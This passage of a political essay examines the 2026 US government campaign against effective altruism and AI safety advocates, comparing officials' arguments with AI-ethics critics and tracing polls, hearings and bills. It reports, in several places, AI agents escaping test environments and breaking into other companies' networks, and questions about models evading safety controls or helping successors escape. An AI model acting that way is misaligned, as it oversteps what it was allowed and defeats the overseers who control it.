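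Hegseth also announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Trump announced a government-wide ban on its tools, which is of doubtful legality according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, objected, calling Anthropic's two exceptions "commonsense policies" (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026)).

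This was a heavy penalty for a company with deep roots in effective altruism, but those roots probably weren't the reason for it. Hegseth demanded unrestricted access to the models, and Anthropic could have granted it without anyone there giving up effective altruism. He would probably have punished any supplier that refused. In August, Fox News' *Pentagon CTO reveals reasoning for Anthropic removal* (2026) still attributed the removal to a dispute over how the Pentagon used AI. The effective altruism label did help Hegseth politically, because he could describe a disagreement about surveillance as a conflict between "Silicon Valley ideology" and American lives.

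The contract dispute doesn't isolate the effect of membership in the effective altruism movement. If the government rejected a grant applicant or a candidate for a post solely for being a member, that would be better evidence that the movement itself had become a liability.

### September 2026

The events that led to the September campaign began with an accident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers store code, disclosed on 21 July. Experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) puts the number of agents at over 1,200. According to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic's agents had also broken out during security tests and reportedly entered the networks of three companies.

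A week after the disclosure, 1,300 employees of American AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automated development of AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing in the resignation note that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Duncan, 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him, and stocks fell.

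Trump answered on Monday with six posts on Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and grouped the fear of an AI takeover with the investigation of his links to Russia and "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That day he also phoned the *All-In* podcast's summit in Los Angeles, where the head of the chipmaker Nvidia was on stage, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*).

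The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that a "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind effective altruism and the calls for AI safety (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) quotes a further vow, dated 16 September, that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The next day, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

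On Saturday 19 September, Trump promised again not to hinder "this incredible Industry" and announced he would create an "AI Force". Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, also mentions an internal White House memo that accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families", apparently a dig at their work on animal welfare.

Sacks thought Anthropic wanted regulation as a weapon against competitors, whereas Trump asked why AI companies wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". These views don't quite fit together, since rules that bankrupted Anthropic wouldn't help it compete. But either one lets a listener dismiss the warning without examining the danger.

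Trump also had economic reasons to dismiss it, which didn't depend on anything written about effective altruism. Forlini reports that the administration feared that the US would fall behind China and that a slowdown in AI would bring down the stock market.

### What the officials share with the ethicists

| Subject | AI-ethics critics | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | A utopian creed with roots in eugenics | A dystopian creed at odds with Americanism |
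| Donors | A few billionaires decide which risks matter | A few billionaires pay to make people afraid of AI |
| Talk of extinction | Speculation that hides present harms | A hoax that could slow the industry |
| AI companies | The main source of harm | A national asset, apart from those that resist or ask for limits |
| Remedy | More rules on data, labour and discrimination, and an end to the pursuit of AGI | Fewer rules and faster building |

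The two sides agree most about donors. They name many of the same people, and both infer that warnings paid for by billionaires with a stake in the issue deserve suspicion. Both arguments are weak because a donor's motives don't determine whether an agent can escape from its test environment. This objection was stronger by September than in 2023 because agents had already escaped.

US officials agree with Gebru and Torres on ideology less than their similar wording suggests. In their paper on TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres condemn the vision of a utopia built on AGI, whether its believers expect salvation or doom. The administration's allies in the technology industry include Marc Andreessen, who promotes effective accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. By Gebru and Torres's reasoning, Andreessen belongs in the same group as the people the Pentagon was attacking.

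Forlini cites survey figures from 2024 showing that about 69% of effective altruists were male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning. Ethicists who find the movement too homogeneous can point to the figures on sex and race, while conservatives looking for a political enemy can point to the figure on politics.

AI ethicists and the US officials who oppose effective altruism are far apart on present harms. Ethicists call extinction a distraction because they want officials to deal with discrimination, pollution and exploited workers. The conspiracy Trump alleged included opponents of data centres, many of whom share the ethicists' environmental worries. He also treated climate change as an earlier hoax of the same kind. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarises the Republican position that state laws against algorithmic discrimination force models to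 distort reality. Those laws are close to what Gebru has been asking for. If officials won this argument completely, ethicists would lose most of their own programme along with the safety movement's.

### Where the officials got the argument

The evidence suggests that the officials' criticism came from investors and their podcasts rather than from AI ethicists. Sacks credited Weiss-Blatt, and Eva Roytburg's account of his post mentions neither Gebru nor Torres. According to Basu, the belief that the panic was manufactured was spreading among Trump's Silicon Valley allies before the president adopted it. In the week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from freely available models. Trump then phoned in to their summit.

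Conservative media also spread the argument. Futrelle traces it through *Breitbart* and the *New York Post*, and quotes a *Breitbart* column from May 2026 that called effective altruism's "sinister globalist goal" the real existential risk. The column's headline was about an organisation paying journalists' salaries, so the movement's opponents were apparently using reporting on its grants. The columnist attacked effective altruists without any theory about transhumanism, and instead described them as left-wing globalists, a familiar enemy for *Breitbart*'s readers.

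The officials' wording fits this route. Representative Foushee had echoed the ethicists closely in 2023, but the officials quoted above talk about China, the military and dystopia. They don't mention eugenics, the most distinctive part of Gebru and Torres's case. Someone who had taken the argument from Gebru and Torres would have had a reason to keep the eugenics charge, since a link to eugenics is much more damaging than a link to shrimp welfare.

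Ethicists may still have helped indirectly. Years of articles linking effective altruism to AI companies made the movement easier to identify as a single opponent, and Weiss-Blatt or Sacks could have picked up some of this from the articles without citing them. FTX also did a lot to make the movement identifiable. The strongest evidence that an outside critic influenced these officials is for Weiss-Blatt, because Sacks named the research he used. But he had an investor's reasons to oppose regulation before he cited it, so the research may have given him figures for a view he already held.

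### How the critics responded

The officials' attacks didn't improve left-wing critics' opinion of effective altruism. While Hegseth was punishing Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute, the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, considered whether the company had finally stood up to the administration. It rejected both sides, answering "Sadly, no" and adding that "the enemy of my enemy is not my friend". It also repeated Gebru's description of effective altruism as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics".

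Torres published a new attack on effective altruism four days after Trump's posts, but said Anthropic's upcoming IPO had prompted it. Torres accused the movement of hypocrisy, citing examples such as a $10 million budget to promote a book by William MacAskill, who was telling interviewers how much of his income he gave away. Administration officials could have used that example, but Torres was warning about the money that Anthropic's shareholders would give to the movement, whereas Sacks and Trump wanted AI companies in general to flourish.

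Other writers opposed both sides. Futrelle thought Trump had criticized the movement for the wrong fault and that its excesses were far worse than pessimism about AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, mocked the administration's "unceasing hostility to both effectiveness and altruism" and argued that effective altruism had given Silicon Valley's rich a justification for oligarchy. These critics' position is consistent, but a busy politician who hears two groups denounce effective altruism may not notice that they want opposite laws.

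*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the clearest statement of an alternative. Greenwood compares AI with drones, which the United States regulated through a long, dull process run by aviation experts who studied realistic risks such as collisions with airliners. Greenwood then imagines a government that instead pays young enthusiasts to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. The comparison is funny and makes a good case for involving experienced regulators. It works less well as an argument against studying loss of control, because the drone-flying dogs are imaginary, whereas OpenAI's agents did break into another company.

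Effective altruists defended themselves too, as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported in November.

### What the public and Congress made of it

In a *Politico* poll that Forlini reported on 23 September, 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so Trump had evidently not persuaded most of the country that the danger was a hoax. Forlini added that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and asked whether officials had given effective altruism its largest audience yet.

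Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety bill, was far from the lead in a crowded congressional primary when a $100 million industry-backed political committee made him its first target. The attack boosted his campaign, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

But growing fear after the attacks doesn't show that the attacks caused it. The agents' break-ins and Amodei's warning were in the news at the same time. Suppose 55% of Americans had seen at least a moderate risk in July, and those events alone would have raised the figure to 70%. A result of 63% would mean that the officials had reduced the figure by 7 points, even though it had risen overall. A pollster could check by showing the Pentagon's post to a random half of the respondents. Republicans' answers would matter most, since Trump has more influence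 over them and their party controls Congress.

House Democrats had raised the danger before the September campaign. On 10 August they sent letters to OpenAI, with 29 signatures, and to Anthropic, with 22, asking how the agents had escaped and whether OpenAI's models had evaded its safety controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape. In a separate letter, they asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings with company heads under oath. Democrats could only request hearings because the majority party decides who testifies.

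The letters show how the politics had changed, though they can't be used to measure the effect of attacks that came a month later. Greg Casar, who led the effort, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In 2023 some Democrats had called talk of runaway AI a distraction. Ted Lieu, who had said that year that biased facial recognition was being neglected, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after the Hugging Face disclosure and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". He had also supported money for the government's AI safety institute in 2024, so his concern wasn't new, but the break-ins clearly made the subject a higher priority for him. Sacks's attack on the movement's donors the previous November hadn't kept him away from it.

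Wang sees the donors' influence here as well. The article notes that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign, and first for Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act on the same day. (American companies can't give directly to candidates, so such totals come from their employees and political committees.) It also traces the two nonprofits that helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier* to effective altruism, partly through one leader's old forum account and a 2016 conference talk. These links are real and voters are entitled to know about them, but they are mostly evidence of contact, the same weak evidence that Brennan complained of in Torres's essays. Helping to organise a letter within a week of an accident doesn't show that the nonprofits bought the opinions of the 1,300 employees who signed it.

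Some Republicans also remained interested in the danger. Senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI by 11 September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders had arranged a private bipartisan briefing for 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face incident and used to work for Open Philanthropy, a connection that would once have interested *Politico*. But Sanders sent the invitations before the Pentagon's post, so they don't show that such a connection was harmless afterwards.

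The "Rogue AI" hearing that Josh Hawley chaired on 30 September is a better place to look, because a senator who wanted to use effective altruism against a witness would do it at a hearing like this one. Altman declined to appear. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that witnesses described the attack on Hugging Face and that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. Hawley, a Republican, wanted developers to be liable for damage ("if you break it, you pay for it"), two weeks after the president had called fear of AI a hoax. Questions in the transcript about a witness's funders or former employers would be a sign that a senator was using effective altruism against them.

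The administration took AI's risks more seriously than its memes suggested. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compared the arrangement to the one under Biden. In June the commerce secretary imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to the temporary removal of its Fable and Mythos models and amounted to a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Officials mocked people who feared powerful models while restricting such models themselves, so their disagreement was partly about who should impose the restrictions.

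By early December Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
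|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended harm to others |

The campaign against effective altruism didn't stop legislators from writing these bills, but it may have made Republicans less willing to support them. Only one Republican backed the SAFE AI Act, which is consistent with that effect but could also reflect the party's older dislike of regulation. Obernolte's and Hawley's votes would be informative, because both had shown interest in the problem before or despite the attacks.

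The bills would give ethicists some of what they have wanted: outside scrutiny of companies and, under the SAFE AI Act, responsibility for harm their models do to third parties. But the bills' shared purpose is to stop dangerous models. The state discrimination laws that Sacks's side wants to remove would be more useful to a worker who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring system.
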